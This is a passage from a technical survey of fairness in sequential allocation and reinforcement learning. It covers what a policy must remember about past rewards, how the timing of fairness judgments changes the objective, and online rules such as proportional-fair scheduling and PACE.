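The formula exactly solves an approximate problem. It maximises the estimated improvement while limiting how far the new policy departs from the old one, but it assumes that the agent will keep visiting the situations the old policy visited. The improvement estimates also assume that the agent returns to the old policy, including its random actions, after the current step.

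In practice, the method rescales the estimates to have the same average and spread across actions at every step. With two actions they become +1 and −1, so the odds on tart rise to $e^2$ to 1, a probability of 88 per cent. The odds would be the same if tart were better by only 0.01. The printed training rule also discounts the increases in welfare a second time when $\gamma$ is below 1, which changes the objective.

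Siddique and colleagues applied the correction to policies from three standard learning algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN. In the otter and abalone model, the corrected policies produced the most even populations and protected the rarer species best, while total reward remained competitive. The results were much weaker in two grid worlds, a 13 by 13 maze with three resources and a 10 by 10 field with four crops. The table shows average rewards for PPO.

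| Policy | Maze, total | Maze, worst-off | Crops, total | Crops, worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 290.0 | 0.03 | 700.3 | 0.01 |
| Corrected while running | 296.5 | 0.22 | 804.1 | 0.03 |
| Trained for Gini welfare | 280.1 | 57.05 | 483.1 | 52.12 |

The correction raised total reward and spread some of it more widely, but it left the worst-off resource with almost nothing. Training for Gini welfare worked far better with PPO, though it substantially reduced total reward on the crop field. It mostly failed with the other two algorithms, where the worst-off resource's average never exceeded 2.8.

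One likely reason for the weak correction is that an agent in a grid needs several steps to reach a neglected crop. A single step towards it has little estimated value if the agent then follows the old policy and turns back. In the species model, by contrast, each action can affect both populations directly.

### Memory against a timetable

These four sets of experiments cover ten environments, counting repeats, and all ten are simulations. Five are small grid worlds, and two of the others use the same otter and abalone model.

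None of the studies compares its method with a policy trained to use the current state and the time step but not past rewards. Such a policy could favour each party in turn, which is enough in several of these tasks. A more demanding test would train both kinds of policy equally well in an environment where luck often favours one party in ways that the current state does not record.

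## How much of the history a policy must store

The designer of a policy that responds to past rewards has to decide what it should record. The server in the doughnut experiment can make about $8 \times 10^{69}$ sequences of choices, but its policy needs to store only the customers' totals, which can form about 97 million combinations. An even shorter record is enough for some objectives, but for others it changes what the policy optimizes.

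### The lead over the worst-off

A policy can shorten its record by subtracting the smallest total from every total, so that (7, 4, 9) becomes (3, 0, 5). This keeps each party's lead over the worst-off party, but not how much anyone has received. Alamdari and colleagues use this form of memory in their lending experiment, where the penalty is the difference between two groups' loan counts. Over 40 loans, the two counts can form 861 pairs, but their difference can take only 81 values.

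Storing the lead is enough whenever adding the same amount $c$ to every total changes the score by an amount that does not depend on the totals. Adding $c$ leaves a difference between two totals unchanged, raises egalitarian welfare by $c$, and raises the generalised Gini function by $c$ times the sum of its weights. If two histories have the same leads, every plan's expected score differs between them by the same constant, so the same plan is best after both.

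Nash welfare does not have this property. The totals (1, 2) and (11, 12) both give leads of (0, 1). Suppose the last action can give either 2 units to the first party or 3 to the second.

| Totals so far | 2 for the first party | 3 for the second party | Higher Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (3, 2), product 6 | (1, 5), product 5 | 2 for the first party |
| (11, 12) | (13, 12), product 156 | (11, 15), product 165 | 3 for the second party |

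Nash welfare responds to proportional gains, and 2 units triple a total of 1 but raise a total of 11 by only 18 per cent. A policy that stores only the lead must treat the two cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Egalitarian welfare favours the first party in both cases. Alamdari and colleagues also tried a memory that resets every total to zero whenever all the totals are equal. It has the same defect, because (11, 12) is stored as (0, 1) if the last reset came at (11, 11).

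Using the lead removes only one number from the record, so the reduction is modest when there are many parties. For the five doughnut customers, the number of combinations falls from 97 million to about 21 million.

### Leaving out the date

With discounting, a policy that tracks the totals may also need the date. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use a record that can make the date unnecessary. They call it the stock, and update it after each reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ by

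$$\mathbf{c}' = \frac{\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{r}}{\gamma}.$$

This rule scales up past rewards instead of shrinking future ones. If $\mathbf{F}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ onward, the total return vector is $\gamma^t(\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{F})$. For the minimum, the geometric mean and the generalised Gini function, multiplying every return by $\gamma^t$ multiplies the score by $\gamma^t$. The factor therefore doesn't affect which plan is best, so with an infinite horizon the policy needs only the state and the stock $\mathbf{c}$.

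The smoothed Nash objective, the sum of $\ln(x_i + 1)$, lacks this property. It ranks (3, 0) and (1, 1) equally, but it ranks the unequal outcome higher if both are halved and the equal outcome higher if both are doubled. Because the ranking depends on scale, a policy for this objective still needs the date.

The drawback of the stock is that it can grow without limit. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 from 20 steps ago counts as about 8.2.

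### When a finite memory is enough

Alamdari and colleagues work out when a fixed-size memory can track how each party is doing. Their status function turns any history into one number per party, such as that party's total reward. The memory has finitely many configurations and a rule that picks the next one from the current configuration, the latest action and the new state. The memory is sufficient if the state and configuration together always determine the status.

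Their first theorem states that a sufficient memory exists if the status takes only finitely many values and, for each value, a finite automaton can recognise the histories that produce it. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a history one step at a time and accepts or rejects it according to the internal state in which it ends. The second theorem is the converse, that the status meets both conditions if a sufficient memory exists.

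To prove the first theorem, Alamdari and colleagues run one automaton in parallel for each possible value of the status and store their internal states in memory. After any history, exactly one automaton accepts, and its value is the current status. The converse holds because a finite environment and a finite memory form only finitely many pairs of environment state and memory configuration. Each pair determines one status, so the status takes finitely many values. An automaton with these pairs as its internal states can recognise a given value by accepting whenever the current pair has that value.

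The second condition matters even when the status is simple. Suppose the status records only whether Ana has received more desserts than Ben. It has just two values, but updating it requires knowing the size of the gap, which can grow without limit.

An unbounded total fails the first condition because a finite memory can't distinguish all its possible values. If the environment has one state and the memory has 1,000 configurations, at least two of the 1,001 whole-number totals from 0 to 1,000 must share a configuration. Discounting doesn't help, because a discounted total is bounded but can still take infinitely many values.

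A fixed horizon removes the problem because it allows only finitely many histories. The totals then take finitely many values, and an automaton can recognise each one. Alamdari and colleagues accept that many policies never run long enough for the theoretical limit to matter.

A policy may also need to store less than the status to act well. If both desserts are always in stock, a policy can keep Ana and Ben level forever by storing a single bit for whose turn it is, even though their totals grow without limit. Similarly, the lead over the worst-off has no upper bound in principle, but a policy that keeps the parties nearly level will encounter only small leads.

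Running totals take little memory. A counter that goes up to 10,000 needs 14 bits, so ten of them need 140 bits. But those ten counters can hold about $10^{40}$ combinations of values, and the policy may need a different decision for each. Long histories are therefore mainly a problem for planning and learning, not for storage.

### Letting old rewards fade

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, limit the record by giving old rewards less and less weight. If party $i$ receives $u_i^t$ at step $t$, its record becomes

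$$Z_i^t = \gamma_p\, Z_i^{t-1} + u_i^t,$$

where the past-discount factor $\gamma_p$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the policy considers only the current reward, and at 1 the record is the ordinary total. In between, a reward from $k$ steps ago has weight $\gamma_p^k$. If no reward exceeds $u_{\max}$, then

$$Z_i^t \le u_{\max}\,(1 + \gamma_p + \gamma_p^2 + \dots) = \frac{u_{\max}}{1-\gamma_p}.$$

With $\gamma_p = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, the record never exceeds 100, however long the run lasts.

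A bounded record can still take infinitely many values, so a planner that uses a table has to round it. With a grid width of 0.1, this example needs 1,000 cells per party at any horizon, while ordinary totals need about 100,000 per party after 10,000 steps. Rounding errors also shrink over time, so their total never exceeds 10. But with ten parties, the table would need $10^{30}$ cells.

Kumar and Yeoh also consider records of the form $\mathbf{Z}' = A\mathbf{Z} + \mathbf{u}$, where the matrix $A$ may mix the parties' records. By a standard result in control theory, such a record stays bounded for every bounded stream of rewards exactly when repeated multiplication by $A$ shrinks any starting record towards zero. The record therefore can't be both bounded and permanent. A plain running average doesn't avoid this problem, because the policy has to know how many steps have passed to update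 it.

In the experiments, ten parties competed for two indivisible resources at every step. Each resource was always worth at least 0.8 to two advantaged parties, and a random amount between 0 and 1 to the other eight. In the training reward, the increase in the record's Nash or egalitarian welfare had a weight of 90 per cent, and total benefit had the remaining 10 per cent. Kumar and Yeoh trained each policy for a million steps, on runs of 100 to 10,000 steps, and measured inequality in the true totals, without fading.

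Policies with no memory produced high inequality at every run length. Policies given the full totals did well on runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no fairer than those with no memory. Policies with fading records could keep inequality low even on the longest runs. A factor of 0.9 was enough under Nash welfare, but egalitarian welfare required 0.99. Kumar and Yeoh attribute this difference to a sparser training signal, since egalitarian welfare changes only when the worst-off party's position changes.

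This is good evidence that fading helps this algorithm learn, but weaker evidence that fading is necessary. A million training steps contain 10,000 runs of 100 steps but only 100 runs of 10,000, so the policies got little training with large totals. Kumar and Yeoh say that full totals should work given enough training, and that some of the weaker policies still seemed to be catching up when training stopped. The experiments also did not test storing each party's lead over the worst-off party, which loses no information needed for egalitarian welfare and stays small as long as the parties' totals are nearly equal.

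### What a fading record forgets

Fading also changes the objective to the welfare of the faded record at the end of the run. With $\gamma_p = 0.99$, a reward received 1,000 steps before the end keeps about 0.004 per cent of its weight. A run that favours one party for 9,000 steps and treats everyone equally for the last 1,000 therefore scores almost the same as one that is balanced throughout.

Kumar and Yeoh defend forgetting past rewards with an example in which Alice is alone for ten steps before Bob joins. Suppose each step has one reward of 1, and the planner always gives it to whoever has the lower recorded total. If past rewards count in full, Bob receives the next ten rewards in a row. The table shows what happens when older rewards count for less.

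| Past-discount factor | Steps until a reward's weight halves | Rewards in a row for Bob | Alice's true lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 7 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 69.0 | 10 | 0 |

After that, the two take turns and Alice roughly keeps what remains of her lead. Kumar and Yeoh think this can be fairer, because Alice's early rewards took nothing from Bob. They also cite psychological research that people give distant events less weight and forgive old wrongs more readily. Hall and colleagues suggest that a society may not want allocations from ten years ago to affect decisions today.

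The psychological findings show how people judge, but they don't establish how a planner should. A more direct solution to the latecomer problem is to start both records when Bob arrives. This excludes Alice's earlier rewards but counts any later imbalance in full. A fading record, by contrast, would erase Alice's lead just as quickly if Bob had been there from the start and the planner had passed him over. Kumar and Yeoh consider full recall especially relevant to long-term healthcare and education funding, where old disparities matter.

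A policy can also limit its memory to a fixed window of recent decisions. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) warns that a long window can play down recent events, and that fairness over the whole window does not guarantee fairness over shorter spans within it. The policy must also store each reward separately until it leaves the window, whereas a fading record needs only one number per party, like the average throughput that radio schedulers keep for each user. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) compares the two methods for remembering observations and finds that, when the fading factor is above one half, an agent learns much more efficiently from the fading record in some environments.

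### Learned summaries and explicit counters

All these records require the designer to know in advance what matters, whereas a recurrent neural network learns what to keep. At each step, the network combines the latest observation with a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes the updated list to the next step. Alamdari and colleagues used a list of 256 numbers for the doughnut problem, although five counters would be enough. The network scored lower than FairQCM, but they consider such a network a workable choice when a good memory is hard to design.

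Recurrent networks are less reliable at counting. The doughnut network used gated recurrent units (GRUs). *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, so they can't track a total that grows without limit. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) found that a related design, the LSTM, learns to count using particular numbers in its hidden state. But according to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), LSTMs and other recurrent networks hold a count as a graded quantity that drifts as the input gets longer. A policy trained on short runs may therefore lose track of who has received what in long ones.

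An explicit counter does not drift. *Reward Machines* (2020) uses finite automata to describe rewards that depend on history, and notes that they can't express a reward that depends on how many times a state has occurred. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the automaton to handle such rewards. These counters are also finite on a real computer, but the designer can make them large enough for any planned horizon. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) points out that a network can also keep its working memory in an external store, though the memory is still needed. The main risk with counters is choosing the wrong ones. A policy that sees only the lead over the worst-off cannot learn to distinguish (1, 2) from (11, 12), because the lead is the same in both.

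People can also read counters. If Ana asks why the assistant bought tart, it can show her that she has 4 and Ben has 1. The numbers in a recurrent network's hidden state have no assigned meaning, though researchers can sometimes find a simpler description of what the network does. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent networks on seven problems in which the agent could not see the full state. They then fitted a small automaton to each network's behaviour. For each memory node and observation, the automaton's table gives the probabilities of the next action and the next node.

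Automata with just three nodes performed nearly as well as the networks. In a maze, for example, the score fell from 8.86 to 8.54. The drop was larger in some harder problems, where one policy had to work in many versions of an environment. In one of these, giving the fitted model a continuous memory eliminated the drop, so the small number of nodes had caused it.

A three-node automaton can track whose turn it is but can't store the totals of five customers, so automata this small suit only fair policies that need little memory. The automaton also only approximates the network. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026), which extracts automata in a similar way, notes that proofs about an extracted automaton apply to the original network only under extra conditions. An organisation that wants the policy's memory to be readable should therefore deploy the automaton itself, or use counters from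 the start if it knows which totals its welfare function needs.

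## Fairness judged in each period, at intervals or on the total

What a policy has to remember also depends on when its results are judged. Alamdari and colleagues show this with an example in which 80,000 vaccine doses go to two countries, A and B, over four months. An economical plan sends 20,000 doses a month to A for two months, then 20,000 a month to B. An even plan sends each country 10,000 a month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses in total, so a welfare function of the final totals scores them the same. Checking every month reveals a difference, because two months into the economical plan A has 40,000 doses and B has none.

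The timing mattered in practice for COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid vaccines. Alamdari and colleagues note that it aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and that its allocation algorithm used past allocations as an input.

### A formula for when to judge

Alamdari and colleagues build a fairness score from three functions. The first is their status function $U$, which here gives the doses each country has received by the end of a history $\tau_t$. The filter $B$ equals 1 on the dates that count and 0 on all others. The extended aggregation function $W_{\text{ex}}$ turns the status vectors from those dates into one number. If the filter selects the dates $t_1, \dots, t_k$, the run scores

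$$W_{\text{ex}}\bigl(U(\tau_{t_1}),\, U(\tau_{t_2}),\, \dots,\, U(\tau_{t_k})\bigr),$$

and a policy's score is the average over its possible runs. Different filters give four kinds of fairness:

- Long-term fairness counts only the final date $T$, so the score is $W(U(\tau_T))$. If the status is each party's total, this is the welfare of realised returns.
- Periodic fairness counts the dates $p, 2p, 3p$ and so on.
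- Anytime fairness counts every step, which is the periodic version with $p = 1$.
- Bounded fairness counts dates that depend on events, such as the delivery of each further million doses.

Per-period welfare also fits the formula, if the status is the latest reward instead of the total.

Checking more often does not by itself require more memory. If the designer adds up the scores from different dates, later actions cannot change the scores already earned, so the state, the totals and the date are still enough. A policy that does not track the date needs a counter from 0 to $p-1$ to determine when the next check is due.

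A policy needs less memory if the status it tracks resets after each fairness check. Suppose two parties each earn 0 or 1 a month for ten years. There are up to 14,641 possible pairs of totals, but if the designer judges each year separately, the policy has to distinguish at most 169 pairs.

### Scoring each date, or following each party

The simplest way to evaluate several dates together is to compute a welfare score for each date and then combine the scores. Alamdari and colleagues call this "timepoint-first". The scores don't record who was behind on each date, so they can't be used to check whether a party that was behind early was ahead later.

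Their alternative follows each party across dates. If $u_{t,i}$ is party $i$'s status at date $t$ and $\bar u_t$ is the average over parties, then

$$d_i = \sum_t (u_{t,i} - \bar u_t)$$

is the party's accumulated lead, or its deficit if negative. The run's score is $-\sum_i d_i^2$, which is highest when everyone's leads and deficits cancel out.

The table compares four vaccine plans, with doses in thousands. Each letter stands for a month in which the whole shipment goes to that country.

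| Plan | Smaller running total, summed over months | A's accumulated lead | Score for balance across dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 60 | 40 | −3,200 |
| ABAB | 80 | 20 | −800 |
| ABBA | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split every month | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up egalitarian scores ranks ABAB and ABBA equally. Following each country over time ranks ABBA higher, because under ABBA A is ahead in the first month and B is ahead for equally long in the third.

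A policy that is fair in this sense has to store the accumulated leads as well as the running totals. Suppose weather decides which country the ship can reach in the first month, and the planner sends the second shipment to the other one. Both countries then have 20,000 doses, whichever came first, so the planner can't tell from the totals which one waited. To balance the leads, the third shipment should go to the country that waited.

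### One indivisible item per period

Strict per-period fairness cannot distinguish fair policies from unfair ones when each period brings a single indivisible item. Suppose Ana and Ben's shop sells one dessert a week, worth 1 to whoever eats it. Each week's rewards are (1, 0) or (0, 1), so Nash welfare is 0 either way. The yearly sum is therefore 0 whether they take turns, Ana eats every dessert, or the assistant throws them all away. Egalitarian welfare is also 0 in all three cases.

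Adding 1 to each reward before taking logarithms gives the assistant a reason to serve the dessert but no reason to share it, because serving either person scores $\ln 2$ and wasting the dessert scores 0. If the dessert is worth 3 to Ana and 2 to Ben, Ana gets it every week, because $\ln 4$ exceeds $\ln 3$. Power means with $p$ between 0 and 1 and the generalised Gini function are meant to promote balance, but they also favour Ana, as the plain sum does, because their scores rise with the only reward that is not zero.

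If two weeks are judged together and each dessert is worth 1 to either person, taking turns scores 1 and serving Ana twice scores 0, so the score distinguishes the two plans again.

*Temporal Fair Division* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2024) compares fairness within each day, over the whole run, and up to each day, which covers everything received so far. One of its standards for indivisible items is envy-freeness up to one good, under which nobody prefers another party's goods to their own once some single good is removed from the other party's set. If only one good arrives in a day, every allocation meets this standard within that day, so the standard has to apply to what people have received so far. The paper proves that with two parties, some allocation always meets the standard both within each day and up to each day. With three or more, it reports an earlier result that meeting the standard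 up to each day can be impossible, even if the planner knows every future item and its value to everyone.

Letting the planner postpone items helps in some cases. Choi and Li (2026) show in *Temporal Fair Division of Indivisible Goods with Scheduling* that if every day brings the same goods, a scheduling buffer of size at least $n/2$ is enough to keep the running allocation envy-free up to one good.

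A planner who knows the future can always meet a weaker standard, proportionality up to one item. It requires each party to have at least $1/n$ of the value so far, by its own valuation, after we add one item it did not receive. Chen (2026), in *Temporal Fair Division*, gives an efficient algorithm that meets this standard after every arrival, and a similar one for chores. But the standard permits long waits. If each vaccine shipment counts as one item, the block plan meets it even though B has nothing after two months, because one more shipment would give B half of the doses delivered so far. The plan fails envy-freeness up to one good on that date, because A would still have a shipment after losing one.

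For goods, Chen's algorithm also ensures that each party's holdings are worth at least $1/(n-1)$ of anyone else's after removing one item. For chores, no such guarantee is possible with three or more parties, whatever the factor.

### Repayment that comes too late

If fairness is judged only on the final total, a plan can count as fair despite a long period of deprivation. The block plan leaves B without vaccine for two months, and the later shipments cannot undo infections that have already happened.

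The problem is partly due to the unit of measurement. If we count each dose once for every month it is available, including the month of delivery, the block plan gives A 140,000 dose-months and B 60,000, while the even plan and ABBA both give each country 100,000. A welfare function of these totals can therefore distinguish the block plan from the other two without checking fairness each month. A country's dose-months are the sum of its running totals, so equalising them is the same as balancing the accumulated leads in the earlier table.

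Better units are not enough for needs that cannot wait, such as heating in January. For these, the designer can set a minimum for every period and apply the welfare function to whatever remains.

Planned compensation may also never arrive. Hall and colleagues simulate an energy controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. When the controller aimed to limit each household's largest total cost, one plan gave a household no grid energy in the first steps and compensated it later. If every new plan postpones the compensation again, the household may never receive energy. A controller that records the household's earlier shortfall can include it in the next plan, but one that uses only future costs cannot.

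### Slot fairness and horizon fairness

Si Salem, Iosifidis and Neglia (2022), in *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation*, study the choice between each period and the total for networks and computing systems. Let $\mathbf{u}_t(x)$ be the parties' rewards from allocation $x$ in time slot $t$. Slot fairness and horizon fairness maximise, respectively,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} F_\alpha\bigl(\mathbf{u}_t(x)\bigr) \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_\alpha\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{u}_t(x)\Bigr).$$

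The function $F_\alpha$ ranks outcomes the same way as the power mean with $p = 1-\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to Nash welfare.

They argue that horizon fairness sacrifices less total reward than slot fairness. In their example, the planner picks one allocation $x$ for the whole run, from 0 up to a maximum set here to 3. The rewards are $(1+x,\ 1-x)$ in odd slots and $(1+x,\ 1+x)$ in even ones. The second party averages 1 whatever $x$ is, so horizon fairness under Nash welfare selects $x = 3$, with averages of (4, 1). Slot fairness selects $x = 0.5$, with averages of (1.5, 1) and half the total reward of horizon fairness.

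The example overstates the advantage. At $x = 3$ the second party gets −2 in every odd slot, which is acceptable only if it can wait for the 4 that follows. The sacrifice also arises because the planner must use the same $x$ throughout. A planner who could tell the slots apart would choose 0 in odd slots and 3 in even ones. Both parties would then average 2.5, with the same total as under horizon fairness and equal payoffs in every slot.

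Si Salem and colleagues then ask whether a planner can achieve horizon fairness when it must choose each allocation before seeing that slot's rewards. They measure the planner's shortfall, called fairness regret, against the best fixed allocation in hindsight. Unless the objective is the plain sum, no policy can guarantee that this shortfall disappears as the run gets longer if the rewards can change without restriction.

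Suppose a planner divides one unit per day between Ana and Ben for the first half of a run. In the second half, one of them receives the whole unit every day, whatever the planner does. If the planner knew in advance who that would be, it could give the other person everything in the first half, and both would average 0.5 per day. Without that knowledge, the planner's safest choice is to split the first half equally, which leads to averages of 0.75 and 0.25. Nash welfare is then about 0.43 instead of 0.5, however long the run lasts. The averages sum to 1 in every case, so a utilitarian planner loses nothing by not knowing.

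Si Salem and colleagues give a policy whose shortfall does tend to zero if the rewards are regular enough. This holds if the rewards' total deviation from their long-run average grows more slowly than the number of slots, or if the deviations cancel out within short blocks, as they do in traffic with a daily cycle. It also holds if the rewards are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. When the deviations are small enough, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, and Si Salem and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee a faster rate.

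Their policy needs little memory. It stores the current allocation, a weight for each party and a few numbers that set the size of its adjustments. After each slot, it changes the allocation to raise the weighted sum of rewards and moves each weight towards $1/\bar u_i^{\,\alpha}$, where $\bar u_i$ is party $i$'s average reward. With $\alpha = 1$, a party with half the average reward of another ends up with about twice the weight.

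The team tested the policy on simulated networks of caches, which keep copies of popular files close to users. When requests were random and arrived in small batches, the policy matched the average rewards of the best fixed allocation. A version that aimed for slot fairness settled on inefficient allocations, because a few requests are a poor guide to what each party needs over time. Regret here is measured against the best fixed allocation, so a policy with no regret may still do worse than one that recognises a pattern and adapts to it.

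### Worst periods, products and rolling windows

Hall and colleagues suggest alternatives to adding the periods' scores, such as judging a run by its worst period, or multiplying the scores when the periods share no common scale. Suppose one plan has a Nash welfare of 9 in one month and 1 in the next, while another has 4 in both. The uneven plan has the higher sum, 10 to 8, but the steady plan has the higher product, 16 to 9, and the higher score in its worst month, 4 to 1. Both alternatives make the problem with indivisible items worse, because one period with a score of 0 makes the whole run's score 0.

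A policy that maximises the expected product of the period scores doesn't need to remember the past, because the product so far multiplies the value of every future plan by the same factor. A policy that maximises the expected score of the worst period, however, has to remember the lowest score so far. Suppose the last month offers either a sure score of 3 or an even chance of 2 or 6. If the worst month so far scored 3, the sure option is better, because the expected worst score is 3 with it and 2.5 with the gamble. If the worst month so far scored 6, the gamble is better, because the expected worst score is 4 with it and 3 with the sure option.

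The table lists what a policy may need besides the state and the date.

| How the designer judges a run | Additional memory |
|---|---|
| Each period's score, added or multiplied | None |
| Each period's score, with only the worst counting | The lowest score so far |
| Running totals on chosen dates, with the scores added | Each party's total |
| Each party's balance across dates | Each party's total and accumulated lead |
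| Rewards in a rolling window of $w$ periods, with the scores added | Each party's last $w-1$ rewards, in order |

Hall and colleagues also suggest a rolling window, which counts only recent rewards. The status of party $i$ is then

$$U_i(\tau_t) = \sum_{k=t-w+1}^{t} r_{k,i}.$$

The order of these rewards matters because the oldest one drops out at every step. With a four-month window, the sequences AABB and BBAA both give each country two shipments. But the shipment that drops out next month went to A in the first sequence and to B in the second, so the next shipment should go to that same country to keep them equal.

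With a 12-month window and one recipient a month, the last 11 shipments can form 2,048 sequences, and a longer window allows more. Kumar and Yeoh avoid this growth by using a fading record of past rewards. With a factor of 0.9, the record gives past rewards about the same total weight as a ten-period window.

A balanced window also limits how long a country waits. If every window of $w$ months contains equally many shipments to A and B, neither country goes more than $w/2$ months without one. The repeating pattern AABB reaches this limit for $w = 4$. If a country can manage for only one month without a shipment, the designer should therefore use a two-month window, which makes the countries take turns.

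## Repeated allocation when future needs are unknown

Many planners have no model of the future. A food bank that receives a pallet of yoghurt has to send it somewhere before it spoils, without knowing what donors will bring tomorrow. Researchers call this online allocation. Items or requests arrive one at a time, and the planner learns what each is worth to each party and must make a final decision about it before seeing the next. Shared computing clusters and mobile networks face the same problem.

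A planner without probabilities for later items cannot work backwards from the deadline. It can still track what each party has already received, and several widely used rules rely on little else.

### The greedy logarithm rule

The simplest approach to Nash welfare is to treat every item as if it were the last. If party $i$ has a total of $x_i$ and values the current item at $v_i$, giving it the item raises the sum of logarithms by

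$$\ln(x_i + v_i) - \ln x_i = \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{v_i}{x_i}\right).$$

This gain increases with $v_i/x_i$, so the planner should give the item to the party with the largest ratio of value to current total. If totals start at zero, the ratio is undefined, and a common remedy is to add a small constant to each total.

Suppose four items arrive for parties A and B. A values each of the first two at 4 and each of the last two at 1, while B values every item at 2. The table shows the greedy rule's choices when 1 is added to each party's total.

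| Round | Values (A, B) | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Recipient | Totals afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | 4/1 = 4 | 2/1 = 2 | A | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (4, 2) | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/1 = 2 | B | (4, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | B | (4, 4) |
| 4 | (1, 2) | 1/5 = 0.2 | 2/5 = 0.4 | B | (4, 6) |

The product of the final totals is 24. Taking turns gives (5, 4), with a product of 20. The best plan in hindsight gives A the first two items and B the last two, for totals of (8, 4) and a product of 32.

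The greedy rule does worse because in round 2 it gives B an item that A values twice as much. This was a reasonable precaution, since B had nothing and might not have valued any later item. If the last two items had been worth (4, 0), the greedy rule would have reached (12, 2), while giving A the first two items would have left B with nothing.

A larger added constant makes the rule less cautious. With any constant above 4, A also wins the second item, and the rule finds the best plan for the original sequence. But in the sequence where B wants nothing later, the same constant leaves B with nothing. Choosing a large constant therefore means relying on neglected parties to have other chances later.

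### The scheduler in mobile networks

Mobile networks use this rule on a very short timescale. A base station sends data to many phones, and the rate each phone can receive changes with its signal. *Convergence of Proportional-Fair Sharing Algorithms Under General Conditions* (Kushner and Whiting, 2002) describes a Qualcomm system in which the station serves one phone at a time in slots of 1.67 milliseconds. Always serving the phone with the highest current rate would leave phones with weak signals with little or no service.

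The proportional-fair scheduler instead compares each phone's current rate $r_i$ with its average throughput so far, $\theta_i$, and serves the phone with the highest

$$\frac{r_i}{d_i + \theta_i},$$

where $d_i$ is a small positive constant. After each slot it updates every average by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \varepsilon\,(I_i\, r_i - \theta_i),$$

where $I_i$ is 1 for the phone it served and 0 for the others. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/(n+1)$ after $n$ slots gives the plain average. A small fixed $\varepsilon$ gives a fading record like the one Kumar and Yeoh propose, with a past-discount factor of $1-\varepsilon$. At 1,000 slots per second, $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ makes the record cover roughly the last ten seconds. Kushner and Whiting recommend fading because a few unusual slots at the start can distort a plain average for a long time.

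The scheduler greedily maximizes the sum of $\ln(d_i + \theta_i)$. Serving phone $i$ raises this sum by about $\varepsilon\, r_i/(d_i+\theta_i)$, apart from a term that is the same for every phone. Greedy rules do not always reach the best long-run result, but Kushner and Whiting prove that this one does under fairly weak conditions. If the rates are bounded and vary in a statistically stable way, the throughputs approach a single limit from any starting point, and no other way of assigning slots has a limit with a higher sum of logarithms. With a fixed $\varepsilon$, the throughputs keep fluctuating slightly around that limit.

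In one example, two phones have average rates of 572 and 128 bits per slot, and their signals fade independently. Alternating between them would give throughputs of 286 and 64. The scheduler gives 429 and 96, which is 50% more for each phone. Each phone still gets half of the slots, but it gets them when its own signal is unusually good.

Stolyar (2005), in *On the asymptotic optimality of the gradient scheduling algorithm*, proves a similar result for a broader family of rules that apply to any concave function of long-run throughputs and to systems that can serve several users at once. Hall and colleagues list fair scheduling in base stations among the fairness methods already used at scale.

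The scheduler needs memory mainly because it doesn't know the distribution of the rates. Once the averages settle, the weights $1/(d_i+\theta_i)$ hardly change, so the scheduler behaves almost like a stationary policy. A planner who knew the distribution could calculate those weights in advance, without recording past service. This fits the earlier result that memory of past rewards loses its value when welfare depends on long-run averages.

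A new phone has no throughput history, and if its average starts at zero, the scheduler will give it slots even when its signal is poor. Kushner and Whiting suggest starting the average at an estimate of the phone's eventual throughput.

### PACE and random arrivals

Gao, Kroer and Peysakhovich (2021), in *Online Market Equilibrium with Application to Fair Division*, apply much the same idea to arbitrary items. In their method, PACE, each party has a budget $B_i$ of artificial money, equal for everyone in the basic fair-division case. When an item arrives, each party bids its value for the item times a multiplier $\beta_i$, and the highest bidder receives it. The multiplier for the next round is

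$$\beta_i = \frac{B_i}{\bar u_i},$$

where $\bar u_i$ is the party's average reward per round so far. PACE keeps each multiplier between fixed limits, so a party with almost nothing cannot win every item. With equal budgets and multipliers inside the limits, the winner is the party with the largest value relative to its average reward. *Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input* (2023) shows that under certain conditions PACE and the greedy rule make the same allocations.

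If the items are independent draws from one distribution, the average rewards under PACE converge to those of the allocation with the highest Nash welfare, which may split items even though PACE gives each item to one party. The expected squared error after $t$ items is at most of order $(\log t)/t$, so the typical error shrinks almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. Each party's average envy per round, meaning how much more it values another party's items than its own, also goes to zero.

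The constant in the proved bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of parties, but PACE did much better in experiments than this bound guarantees. Gao and colleagues tested it on two real datasets, with 1,500 and 2,876 parties, and a synthetic dataset with 100. By the time ten items per party had arrived, most of the quantities they tracked were on average within 5 per cent of their ideal values.

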